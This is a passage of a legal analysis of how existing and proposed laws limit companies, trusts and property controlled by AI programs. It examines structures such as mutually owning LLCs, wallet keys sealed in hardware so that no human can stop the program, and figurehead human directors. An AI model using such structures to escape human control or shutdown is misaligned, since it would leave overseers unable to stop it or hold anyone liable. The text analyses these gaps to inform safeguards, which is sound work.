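Ohio's bill would regulate company management. Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025. Claggett promised amendments after that hearing. The bill will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

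The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as originally written, defines AI as software, machines or systems that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including learning or problem solving. The definition covers outputs from "rules-based logic" as well as from data-driven algorithms. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity center at Cleveland State University, objected that this would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Claggett agreed to tighten the language. For controlling companies, though, a broad definition has an advantage, because Bayern's storage broker needs only a fairly simple program, which a definition limited to advanced models would miss.

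The Ohio bill defines a person as a human being or "any entity recognized as having legal personhood" under Ohio law, but excludes AI systems. An Ohio LLC is therefore still a person when software controls it. On this point, neither the bill nor Idaho's statute affects company A.

An AI system may not be appointed or serve as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in any similar role. Any purported appointment "is void and has no legal effect".

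This works well for a company with human owners. Suppose Harbor Cart LLC's operating agreement replaces Rosa as manager with a program. The appointment is void, and Rosa and Tom can run the company or choose a human manager. The bill leaves open whether a contract the program made in the meantime still binds the company.

The bill works badly when applied to P's companies. Its wording is broad enough that a court could well hold that a program which makes every decision "serves as" a manager. But the only stated consequence is that an appointment is void, and neither company's operating agreement appoints the program to anything. The bill does not impose a fine, provide a replacement manager or order the company to dissolve.

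A founder could also name a human manager who is contractually bound to follow the program. This would probably satisfy the bill. It would also restore the human collaborator LoPucki wanted, which would be better than having nobody, although a manager who never disagrees with the software provides little control.

Meanwhile the clause might catch a business that is under human control. If Andon Market were in Ohio, a court could easily find that Luna fills a "manager, or similar role" in a corporation. Nobody can switch off the program behind A and B, as Andon Labs can with Luna, yet P's lawyers would have the better defence. (The clause applies to "any" legal entity, but Ohio may have trouble applying it to companies formed in other states.)

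**Holding property.** The law may not recognize AI systems as "legal entities capable of owning, controlling, or holding title" to any property. This clause denies AI a legal status but, despite the word "controlling", does not forbid software to control property in practice. A's bank account belongs to A, so the program can go on deciding how to spend the money without owning or holding title to anything.

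Under the bill, any assets that an AI system generates or manages belong to "the person responsible" for its development, deployment or operation. The bill does not rank these three roles. Anthropic developed the model used by Andon Market and Andon Labs deployed it, so a literal reading could assign the shop's inventory to either company. Presumably the bill is not intended to give a model developer the property of every business that uses its model.

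The clause is circular when applied to company A. A operates the program and is a "person", so the bill attributes A's assets to A. A court could instead attribute them to P, who deployed the program, but that would return the $40,000 P gave away, which seems unlikely to discourage founders.

The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" is responsible for any harm it causes, even when someone has misused it. The developer or manufacturer is liable only for defects or negligence. Owners must properly oversee any system that could affect human welfare, property or public safety.

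The bill defines "owner" to include any human being or entity that "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over the system. A is an owner because it operates the program, but making A supervise the program is useless as a safeguard, because the program runs A. P is arguably an owner too, because P created and deployed the program, and the definition doesn't clearly stop applying when P withdraws from the two companies. If courts read it that way, P would remain responsible for harm that the program did later. That would largely remove one of the main reasons to set up an algorithmic entity, which is to escape liability. The definition of "owner", which doesn't depend on denying personhood to AI, is therefore probably the most useful part of the bill against such companies.

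**Veil piercing.** The bill restricts claims against a parent company, controlling entity or "key stakeholders" through veil piercing. A claimant must show one of three things:

- someone deliberately gave an AI subsidiary or shell company too little money to pay damages;
- someone used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability;
- the parent or stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while sheltering behind layers of companies.

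A claimant against A could try to use the second ground, but A's only owner is B, which owns nothing except its interest in A. The claimant would have to persuade the court that P is still a key stakeholder.

Ohio's clause also protects the people behind the company, who are not liable for violations of the new chapter unless the claimant proves one of these grounds. The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1746* has nearly the same list but words it as a permission, so courts "may pierce the corporate veil" in cases of significant harm when one of the grounds exists.

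The two bills are otherwise so similar that they must share a template. Ohio's bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, his official summary for Ohio legislators. Missouri's bill has the same unused definition.

### Whether to ban AI personhood at all

Supporters of these laws mostly worry that people and companies will use AI to avoid blame. Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed", not a machine that someone hid behind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Ohio legislators that a corporation might otherwise deploy an AI system, let it cause harm and then disclaim responsibility for its "AI agent".

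This is a reasonable worry about the future. If software were a legal person, its developer could argue that the software alone was liable, and the software might own nothing. Under current law, however, nobody can shift liability to software, because only a person can be liable. Limited liability is what protects a company's owners today, and none of the four enacted laws changes it. The customer whom Harbor Cart LLC could not fully compensate would be no better off in Idaho than in a state without a nonpersonhood statute, even if software ran the cart.

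Product liability law may leave a gap. TechNet, an industry group whose members include several leading AI firms, opposed the Ohio bill partly because it thought product liability law already covered defective design. Scott disagreed, arguing that this law generally doesn't treat software as a product. If Scott is right, the bill's liability clauses might help injured people, but its personhood clause would not.

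The other argument in favour concerns the status of human beings. Michele Reneau, who sponsored the Tennessee bill in the House, described it as protecting "inalienable rights that belong to humans". Hoel and Aguirre develop the argument further. They argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood. They also think that almost any legal rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment, and that companies run only by machines are one way this could happen. They therefore recommend that humans keep control of AI systems, that AIs be registered, and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions. The first recommendation directly addresses the problem of AI-run companies, which the enacted laws do not.

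Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, is the main critic. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that legislatures are permanently settling a scientific question that remains open. In a survey he cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost would add a ten-year sunset clause, so that the ban expires unless legislators renew it. Failing that, he wants a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

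"Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal any of these laws. But repeal takes time and effort that legislators may prefer to spend elsewhere. Maynard can run only eight bills a year in Oklahoma, and few members would use one of their eight to reopen the debate over AI personhood. A sunset clause would force legislators to reconsider the law. Rost's comparison with the Dickey Amendment, after which federal funding for gun violence research fell by 96 percent, is much less convincing because, as he admits, none of these bills affects research funding.

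Liebman instead criticizes the statutes as incoherent, because they deny personhood to some nonhuman things while preserving it for corporations. Senator Michelle Stennett raised the same point in Idaho in 2022, and Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with corporate personhood. The inconsistency is real if legal personality is meant to recognize moral worth. It is less of a problem if legislatures grant legal personality because it is useful, as they do with companies, since they can then withhold it from software on the ground that it would not be useful there.

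Whether AI is conscious is mostly irrelevant to controlling AI-run companies. Harbor Cart LLC can own a cart even though no one thinks it has feelings. A legislature could forbid software to run a company alone without taking a position on whether software is sentient. Ohio's bill includes both such a ban and a declaration that AI is nonsentient. Claggett defends the declaration by appealing to the image of God in human beings. Dropping it would remove much of Rost's objection without reducing the state's control over companies.

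In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that advises on law reform, raised legal personality for some AI systems as a possible, if radical, answer to its concern that an autonomous system might cause harm for which no person was liable. It also discussed the difficulties, such as deciding which systems would qualify and how they would pay damages, but made no proposals for reform. English company law already has a more direct obstacle to a company run entirely by software, since every company must have at least one human director.

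## Property and trust rules that limit what software can hold

P's program can spend company A's $40,000 because A owns the money and has agreed to act as the program decides. If P had instead put $40,000 of bitcoin in a wallet that only the program could use, without forming a company, the program could still spend the bitcoin but would not own it. There would be no company to own it either, so under property law the owner would have to be someone else.

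### Title and control

Title is the legal right to a thing, which a court will enforce against other people. Only a legal person can have title. Factual control is the ability to move or use the thing. A parking attendant with the keys to a customer's car controls it without having title to it, and software can control anything that responds to a computer in the same way.

Bitcoin is the clearest case because control of it depends on a private key, a long secret number. The key produces the digital signature that the network requires before it moves any coins. The network can check the signature but not whether a human produced it.

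How much control a program has over a wallet depends on who else can get at the key. If the key sits on an ordinary server, the operator can copy it or shut the server down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, disputes the marketing claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. It distinguishes "intelligence autonomy" (the ability to act on one's own learning) from "execution autonomy" (resistance to tampering and shutdown), and argues that the claims about wallets involve neither. A wallet mostly gives an agent a convenient way to pay, and Luna already spends ordinary dollars with a debit card.

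Some designs keep the key away from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a signing service, Turnkey, that keeps keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. The agent requests a signature, and the service can refuse if the payment is too large or goes to an address not on an approved list.

The same hardware can also prevent humans from controlling the program's money. If the program generates its own key inside the sealed environment, nobody can extract the key or sign in the program's place. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that this includes the person who deployed it. Its example is Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Some of these agents have gone extinct. Whoever supplies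 the hardware can presumably switch it off, but the coins would then stay at an address that nobody could sign for.

P's attempted gift of $40,000 to the program probably fails, because a gift needs a recipient who can own it. P would keep title, and the coins would pass to P's heirs, who might be unable to access them. If P instead clearly gave up the money for good, an American court might treat it as abandoned property, which ordinarily belongs to the next person who takes possession and means to keep it. The program could not become the owner this way, but someone who later obtained the key might.

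The title rule does little to control spending, since a web host that accepts bitcoin may not ask who is paying. As with LoPucki's ransom program, the rule matters more for activities that need a court's protection or a long contract.

### What the software produces

Ownership of physical products is fairly easy to determine. If P's machine prints chairs from P's plastic, P owns the chairs. One of the relevant rules is accession, under which the owner of a thing also owns the new things it produces. For example, a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf.

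Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to extend this rule to ideas. He applied for two British patents, on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. He argued that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in December 2023.

The Patents Act 1977 allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone with a better right to the invention (such as the inventor's employer), or to a successor of either. The court held that an inventor must be a natural person. DABUS was a machine, so there was no inventor through whom Thaler could claim. Thaler could not rely on accession either, because that rule concerns new tangible property that comes from existing tangible property. The court saw "no principled basis" for applying it to the concepts and descriptions DABUS had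 produced.

Nobody received the patents, although many people would expect rights in a machine's output to go automatically to the machine's owner. The court stressed that it was interpreting one statute, not deciding whether AI-generated inventions ought to be patentable. It also accepted Thaler's account of the facts without investigating it. If he had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different".

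That exception means the ruling does little harm to ordinary businesses, since an engineer who works with an AI system can often honestly claim to have devised the result. Company A has no such engineer. If it hired one, it could get a British patent as the employer, but only for something the engineer had actually devised. A could also falsely name someone as the inventor. The court noted that the patent office does not check whether a genuine and plausible statement about the inventor is correct, so a false name might well get through unless a competitor challenged it.

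American courts reached the same result on patents in 2022. Thaler's copyright case concerned "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture generated by another of his systems. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, his application listed the system as the only author and himself only as the copyright owner. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed that a human being must be the author in the first instance. On March 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the court can still take up the question later.

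Legislatures can assign an owner to computer-generated works. The UK's 1988 copyright statute, as originally passed, gave the copyright to the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. Under the American rule, anybody may copy a picture that company A's program makes entirely by itself. The company would have to rely on secrecy or human employees to make money from creative work. This would handicap a publisher but barely affect a storage broker or a chain of vending machines.

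### Who owns a program's coins

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: "things in possession", such as a car, and "things in action", such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by suing. Bitcoin fits neither category, but under the UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, that alone does not prevent a thing from being the object of property rights. The Act took effect on December 2, 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

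Courts had mostly reached this conclusion already. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that the Act, which closely follows the Commission's draft bill, is consistent with recent cases and removes the remaining uncertainty. The Act does not list the assets that qualify, say who owns them or define control, and leaves those questions to the courts. It allows bitcoin to be owned without changing who can be an owner.

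Suppose P's program runs on P's server and earns $600 in bitcoin by storing a stranger's files. The simplest analysis is that P offered the storage through the program, so P made the contract and owns the payment. If P has died or abandoned the program, that analysis no longer works well. Accession is a doubtful substitute, because the Supreme Court described it as a rule about tangible property. The judges were dealing with inventions, though, and a later court could decide that coins are more like calves. (Ohio's bill would assign such property to whoever is responsible for the system.)

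American law deals with control more directly in Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions that each state adopts for itself. Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", which include bitcoin. The version in New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* begins "A person has control". The person must be able to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record and must have the exclusive power to stop others from doing so. The person must also have the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else, as Kentucky Legislature's *Control of controllable electronic record* shows. Finally, the person must be readily identifiable as having these powers, for which a cryptographic key is enough.

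The Code defines a person as a human being or legal entity, so a program never has control in this sense, even if it alone can move the coins. If the key is in sealed hardware that P can't override, P does not have control either. P may then own coins that nobody legally controls.

*N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 9-107A*, which Public.Law lists as having taken effect on June 3, 2026, applies the same test to a lender who takes digital assets as security. A lender with control has priority over one who has only filed a public notice. Nobody could give a lender that priority over coins that only a program can move, so those coins would be poor collateral.

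However, Article 12 protects people who accept the coins. Someone who gives value, obtains control in good faith and has no notice of another person's claim takes the asset free of that claim. If the program spends $900 of P's bitcoin on web hosting, P ordinarily can't recover the coins from an innocent host. The rule is sensible because trade would be difficult if recipients had to investigate every coin's history, but it also means that sellers seldom need to worry about a program's lack of title.

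### Trusts as an alternative to a company

A trust seems to offer a way around the problem because it separates title from benefit. A trustee holds title to property and must use it for someone else, the beneficiary, or occasionally for a purpose. P could transfer the $40,000 to a trustee with instructions to pay for the program's servers and otherwise follow the program's decisions.

The trustee must be a legal person. If P names the program as trustee, the trust doesn't necessarily fail, because a court can appoint a replacement, but the replacement will also be a legal person. P could instead name company A, which would put the program back in charge. But American states generally require a company that offers trustee services to have a banking or trust licence, and a regulator would presumably want to examine the company's management.

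A human trustee cannot promise to obey every instruction. Most states have adopted some form of the Uniform Trust Code, another model statute, under which the trust document cannot excuse the trustee from acting in good faith. Many also allow a "directed trust", in which somebody else tells the trustee what to do. Under the model law on directed trusts, the trustee must still refuse an instruction if following it would be wilful misconduct. Such a trustee is roughly the reluctant human collaborator LoPucki wanted, and companies A and B have nobody in that position.

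A private trust also ordinarily needs a beneficiary, because there must be someone in whose favour a court can enforce it, as an English court explained in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* in 1804. A program cannot go to court, so a trust for its benefit fails. Company A can be a beneficiary because it is a legal person, but the program would then decide whether A tried to enforce the trust.

Charitable trusts are the main exception. They have a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, they can last forever, and a public official such as the attorney general can enforce them. The purpose must benefit the public, so a trust for AI safety research could qualify, but a trust to keep P's storage broker running could not.

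English courts also tolerate a few private purpose trusts, mainly for graves and particular animals. In *Re Dean* (1889), a man had left £750 a year for the upkeep of his horses and hounds for up to fifty years, and the court upheld the gift although the animals could not enforce it. Like a horse, a program may have money spent on it but has no claim to the money. English judges have refused to add to these exceptions, so a trust to maintain a program would very probably fail in England.

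Other places are much more generous:

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who can enforce the purpose | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| English trust for an animal or grave | Trustee | Nobody directly | Usually 21 years |
| Purpose trust under the Uniform Trust Code | Trustee | A person named in the trust or appointed by a court | 21 years |
| Delaware purpose trust | Trustee | A person named in the trust or appointed by a court | None |
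| Cayman STAR trust | Trustee, including a locally licensed one | The trust's "enforcer" | None |
| Cayman foundation company | The company | A supervisor, or others named in its constitution | None |

The Uniform Trust Code would let P set up a trust to keep the program running for 21 years. If a court finds that the trust has more money than this purpose requires, the surplus goes back to P or P's successors. A program that needed $6,000 a year for servers therefore could not safely build up $5 million, as long as someone asked a court to review the trust.

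Delaware and the Cayman Islands remove the time limit. Cayman STAR trusts, named after a 1997 statute, can exist for almost any lawful purpose. Cayman law also allows foundation companies, which can operate without shareholders. Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2025* (2025) recommends the form for crypto projects and mentions "AI-driven decision-making" as an option. However, a foundation company without members must have a supervisor, and its secretary must be a licensed local firm.

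In several jurisdictions, a trust or foundation could therefore lawfully hold assets for a program's purposes. Whether this makes the program safer depends on the founder's purpose, because the enforcer's job is to make the trustee carry it out. If the purpose is to keep a program running and follow its decisions, a trustee who switches it off because it is harming people might face a claim for breach of trust. The trustee would probably win if the program was breaking the law, because no court will enforce an unlawful purpose. The case would be harder if the program's behaviour was harmful but lawful. To make purpose trusts act as a control, a legislature could give a public official the power to enforce them, as with charities, and let the trustee stop the software at any time without liability.

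### Truth Terminal's wallet

The bot Truth Terminal shows how these rules apply to real money. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released it on the social network X in 2024 to post jokes and reflections on its existence. According to The Information, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. Someone then created a joke cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, as a tribute, and the bot promoted it. Within ten days the currency was worth over $500 million. Agnew reports in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the bot's own share came to more than a million dollars, and some people called it the first AI millionaire.

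Andreessen could not legally make a gift to a program. If he meant to create a trust for the bot's development, it would probably have failed for lack of a beneficiary, and the money would have gone back to him. The sensible reading, which The Information's account supports, is that he was helping to fund Ayrey's project. On that reading, the bitcoin belonged to Ayrey, as did any tokens that other people sent and Ayrey accepted.

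The bot did not have factual control either, so it could not sell any of the currency whose price it greatly influenced. In a post that ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reproduces, Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet himself, would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)", and would leave its holdings alone until then. He also wrote that the bot had written all its own posts, but he told Agnew that he selects among the branches of text it generates.

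Ayrey kept his own 1.25 million Goatseus Maximus tokens separate from the bot's wallet, but without a trust or company, both sets of tokens were his. His creditors could have claimed them, and his heirs would have inherited them. Pandey reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that after a review, Ayrey found himself legally responsible for the wallet and the bot's intellectual property.

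In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to take over both. It would provide legal and development support and protect the bot from outside interference, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). Once the foundation has title, the people who run it decide what happens to the money, within its rules, even if Ayrey dies or goes bankrupt. Those rules might require them to consult the bot, but the bot could not sue them if they ignored it.

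Ayrey described the foundation as a short-term solution and said the eventual aim was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Property law offers no way to do that, so he would need either a statute that lets software own things or a company like A that the bot controlled.

### Property without an owner

English law leaves very little property ownerless. When a company dissolves, whatever it still owns ordinarily passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia* ("ownerless goods"). The Crown also takes the estate of a person who dies without a will or close relatives, and it can disclaim property it does not want. If a dissolved company's bitcoin were in a wallet that only a program could use, the Crown would own the coins but not have the key. The program could keep spending them unless officials could seize the hardware.

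American states can take property that has no owner, a power called escheat. Their unclaimed property laws also make banks and other holders hand over assets to the state after the owner has been out of touch for several years. Many of these laws now cover cryptocurrency. They work when an exchange holds the coins for a customer, because the exchange must report the account, but nobody reports a wallet whose key is inside a program.

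P's two companies, A and B, are each other's only members. If both dissolve and A has $25,000 left after paying its creditors, the money goes to B, whose own surplus would go back to A. A liquidator would probably have to treat the money as unclaimed and pay it to the state. A legislature could remove the doubt by providing that the state receives any surplus to which no human being or independent organisation is entitled.

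A more radical answer is to let software own property itself. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. The article models humans and powerful AIs today as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking although both would be better off at peace. It argues that property rights would let them make many small trades, which would give each side a reason to keep the peace.

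The argument has some force, because a program that owns property has something to lose. But it depends on the AI having lasting goals of its own and expecting courts to treat it fairly. For a simple storage broker that already runs company A, direct ownership would add little except a second way to hold money without a human owner.

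## Company laws that require a human in charge

Directors sit on the board that runs a corporation or a British company. Many countries' company laws require some or all directors to be human beings, which keeps software out of those seats without mentioning it. Most of these rules are older than any program that could do the job. Ohio's bill would exclude AI systems explicitly, by voiding their appointment.

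| Form | Provision | Who may be in charge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | General Corporation Law § 141(a)–(b) | Human directors, unless the charter replaces the board | In force |
| Delaware LLC | LLC Act §§ 18-101, 18-402 | Members, or any person the agreement names, including a company | In force |
| UK company | Companies Act 2006, s 155 | At least one human director | In force since October 2008 |
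| UK company | Companies Act 2006, s 156A | Human directors only, with exceptions | Passed in 2015, not commenced |
| UK limited liability partnership | LLP Act 2000, s 2 | Two or more members, who may all be companies | In force |
| German GmbH (private limited company) | GmbH Act § 6(2) | Human managing directors only | No repeal known |
| Swiss corporation and GmbH | Code of Obligations arts 707(3), 809(2) | Humans only | No repeal known |
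| Swiss foundation | Commercial Register Ordinance art 120 | Human trustees only | No repeal known |

### Delaware's optional board

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person. Bayern therefore thought it impossible to create a corporation that needed no humans, but LoPucki reads the statute differently. The statute puts a board in charge of each corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's charter. That suggests the board is optional, and a corporation without a board has no directors who must be human. If a charter removes the board, the statute gives the board's powers to whatever "person or persons" the charter names, and an LLC counts as a person.

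LoPucki tested this by filing a charter for BA 230 Corporation that gave the company no board and made BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. LoPucki then described a pair of corporations that manage each other. The subsidiary issues all its shares to the parent and the parent issues none, so nobody can vote the software out. A few courts have recognised owners of corporations that never issued shares, so the founder might later claim to own the parent. To prevent that, LoPucki suggests having a company act as the founder, renounce its rights and then dissolve.

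The test incorporation adds little to the statutory text, because an official who accepts a filing does not rule on whether every clause in it is valid, and because the test put an LLC in charge, not a program. But LoPucki is probably right, since several corporate law scholars also treat the board as a default rule. The question makes little practical difference, because a founder who wants no humans can use an LLC.

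Delaware could amend its LLC statute to require a human manager, but that alone would achieve little. The operating agreement can eliminate a manager's duties of care and loyalty, leaving only a basic obligation to deal in good faith. The manager could then follow the AI program's instructions without breaching any obligation. To be effective, the amendment would also have to make some of those duties mandatory.

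### British companies and partnerships

Since October 2008, every British company has needed at least one director who is a natural person. If the only human director dies or resigns, the company continues to exist, but the government can order it to appoint a replacement. The company and its officers commit an offence if they disobey.

A British board may have one human director and any number of corporate directors, which are companies that serve as directors of other companies. P's companies A and B could therefore join a board with one human and outvote that person on everything. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, and Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the existing permission was "unlikely to endure". Ministers have still not brought the ban into force. The ban would at least stop software from controlling a British board by majority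 vote.

The director rule does not apply to a limited liability partnership, or LLP, which is a separate legal person with no board. Its members may all be companies. Bayern and colleagues suggest that two corporate members could agree that the LLP will act as a program decides, much as an American operating agreement can provide. If the members are British companies, each still needs a human director. If they are American LLCs like A and B, there may be no human anywhere in the structure, although the members must still authenticate the LLP's accounts.

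In a more speculative version, both members leave at the same moment. A lone member who carries on an LLP for more than six months risks personal liability for its debts, but that rule wouldn't apply here because no member would remain. No statute ends the LLP automatically, but it probably wouldn't last long. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, or the registrar could strike it off for failing to file accounts, which only members can authenticate.

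### Germany and Switzerland

Only humans may be managing directors of a German GmbH. Critics have challenged the rule on constitutional grounds, but in 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule barring companies from acting as insolvency administrators. Brensing (2026), who favours structured cooperation with AI systems over control of them, reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development. Any GmbH in the pilot will need a human managing director.

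German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH can lose all its members, for instance by inheriting its only member's shares. A few think such a company could carry on permanently, and a few others think any transaction that leaves a GmbH without members is void. Most hold that the company survives for a transitional period and must then dissolve. One of their main objections to a permanent memberless GmbH is that it would have no body capable of making decisions.

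Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make the decisions. This answers the objection as German lawyers framed it, but the company would still need a human managing director, and there would be no members to dismiss that director if he or she ignored the program. (The article also reads the GmbH Act as requiring a human member. That must be wrong, since German corporations routinely own GmbH subsidiaries outright.)

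Swiss law blocks more of Bayern's techniques. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* (2016), Daniel Häusermann replied to Bayern that software may manage a Swiss entity's activities, but the entity must have a governing body of one or more humans. Switzerland also prohibits memberless corporations and LLCs. P's cross-owned pair would fail there too, because a subsidiary may not own all of its parent's shares.

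The exception is the foundation, a fund with legal personality that a founder dedicates to a purpose and that has no members. Häusermann thinks that a non-profit foundation could own the software and have the software's activities as its purpose. Bayern and colleagues, who include Häusermann, add that the purpose must benefit somebody, so a foundation that ran a program purely for the program's own sake might be invalid. P's storage broker might qualify, because a foundation may exist to preserve a business that it operates, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court treats everyone with a stake in the business as a beneficiary.

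Such a foundation would still have human trustees, at least three under the government's guidelines, and a public authority would supervise it permanently. This is one of the safer ways to set up an ownerless business run by software, because several people would have the power to stop the program and a legal duty to watch it.

Häusermann doubted that most people would want ownerless entities. He expected more demand for software-run entities with human beneficial owners, who would want a say in how the entity operated. Andon Market fits that prediction, although one shop is not much evidence.

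### What a human director adds

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for AI agents, assumes that someone can trace an AI system's actions to a legal person, and that a company's responsibility always leads back to identifiable humans. Companies A and B are counterexamples. A rule requiring a human director makes the assumption true, at least formally.

A human director can be personally penalised for failing in the role. English law requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. If a company files its accounts late, its directors commit an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to file on time. A court can disqualify an unfit director of an insolvent company from running any company for two to fifteen years, and breaching the ban is a crime.

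Directors may delegate, but they remain responsible. The leading English example is the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, the court disqualified three former directors who had failed to supervise the business properly. The judge held that directors must stay informed enough about the company's business to do their job, and must keep supervising whatever they delegate. The principle doesn't depend on delegating to a person, so a director who gave a program a debit card and never looked at the bank statements would be in much the same position as the Barings directors.

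Delaware law requires less of directors. A corporation's charter can free them from paying damages for carelessness, and courts generally hold a director liable for poor oversight only in cases of bad faith, such as making no attempt to monitor the company. A director who reads a monthly summary from the software and asks an occasional question would probably avoid liability.

Under Swiss law, a director who lawfully delegates management to other people is liable only for choosing, instructing or monitoring them badly, but one who delegates unlawfully is liable for the delegate's acts as if the director had performed them. Bayern and colleagues think Swiss courts might treat delegation to software as unlawful. However, the shareholders could promise to cover the director's losses, and a director with a good enough indemnity might stop paying attention.

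### Directors who only sign

Suppose P forms a British company, Stowe Storage Ltd, and pays Nina £4,000 a year to be its only director. An AI program makes every decision, and Nina signs whatever needs a signature. P gives the shares to companies A and B and leaves the business. Stowe Storage complies with the rule requiring a human director from its first day.

Nina may not have breached the duty of independent judgment. The Companies Act lets directors act as the company's constitution authorises, so P could have included a clause saying that directors should follow the program. But the duty of care has no such exception, and any clause excusing Nina from liability for negligence would be void. If the program spent customers' refunds on new servers and Nina signed without reading, she could be liable.

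Somebody would have to bring the claim, though. Nina owes these duties to the company, but the program controls both the company and its shareholders. As long as Stowe Storage pays its bills and files its returns, probably nobody will ask how Nina makes decisions. If the company fails, a liquidator could sue her and the government could apply to disqualify her. The threat of personal ruin may still make Nina careful, depending on what she owns and whether she understands the risk.

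Nominee directors existed long before AI. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), the court disqualified a resident of Sark, in the Channel Islands, who had acted as a nominee director of more than a thousand companies. Every one of them had a human director, but he could not have exercised judgment over that many businesses.

English law has two doctrines for identifying the people who run a company. A de facto director is someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. A shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. The program behind Stowe Storage would be a shadow director if it were a person. Because it is not, the court would have to look for a human behind it, but P has gone.

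If P had stayed and adjusted the program every month, knowing that Nina always followed it, P could well be a shadow director. In *Secretary of State v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that real influence over a company's affairs is enough, even if it does not cover everything the company does. Bayern and colleagues warn that a programmer may become the only person with any influence over a software-run company, and that company law has "little or nothing to say about programmers". This seems too pessimistic for England, although no court is known to have applied the shadow director doctrine to a programmer. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses is not in the same position, because it gives no directions about any particular business.

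Courts have also interpreted "de facto director" narrowly. In *Revenue and Customs v Holland* (2010), Michael Holland had run 42 companies through a single corporate director, of which he was a director. The companies paid dividends without keeping enough money for tax. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two that Holland was not a de facto director of the 42 companies, because everything he did was within his role at the corporate director. The decision means that a human who acts through a corporate director may escape liability even when everyone knows who made the decisions, which is a good argument for requiring a human on each company's own board, as the 2008 rule does.

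LoPucki notes that German law also makes members of a GmbH liable to the company if they intentionally, or through gross negligence, let a person who may not be a director manage its business. A court might extend this to members who hand the business to software, though the word "person" is an obstacle, as it is in the English definition of a shadow director.

Unlike Nina, directors may not know that they have become figureheads. Bayern and colleagues describe a more ordinary process, in which a board consults a useful AI system, comes to rely on it and eventually stops questioning it. They suggest watching how often the directors turn to the system, what they ask it, and how often they cite its answers to justify their decisions. These are sensible things to measure, but a director who repeatedly agrees with good advice looks much like one who has stopped thinking, and the difference may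 show only when the advice is bad.

### LoPucki's claim about most entity forms

LoPucki claims that software can lawfully control most kinds of entity, not just LLCs, both in the United States and abroad. He checks the US statutes governing the main business forms for any requirement that a human be in control, and concludes that algorithmic entities are "probably possible" under Delaware's corporation law and the model acts for corporations, partnerships, limited partnerships and LLCs. His own test company supports his conclusion about Delaware.

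This method has a few weaknesses. A statute that doesn't mention a human controller does not necessarily authorise a company without one. More importantly, counting legal forms ignores how many businesses use each one. The ordinary British company, the GmbH and the Swiss corporation are the standard choices for business in their countries, and all three require a human in office. Häusermann, whom LoPucki thanks for help with Swiss law, found that every Swiss private entity needs a human governing body.

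So the claim describes most companies poorly, but it may still be fairly accurate about what a determined founder can do, because the founder needs only one suitable legal form. A British founder who can't use a company can try an LLP and, if no British form is suitable, can use an American LLC.

### Control, registration and readable decisions

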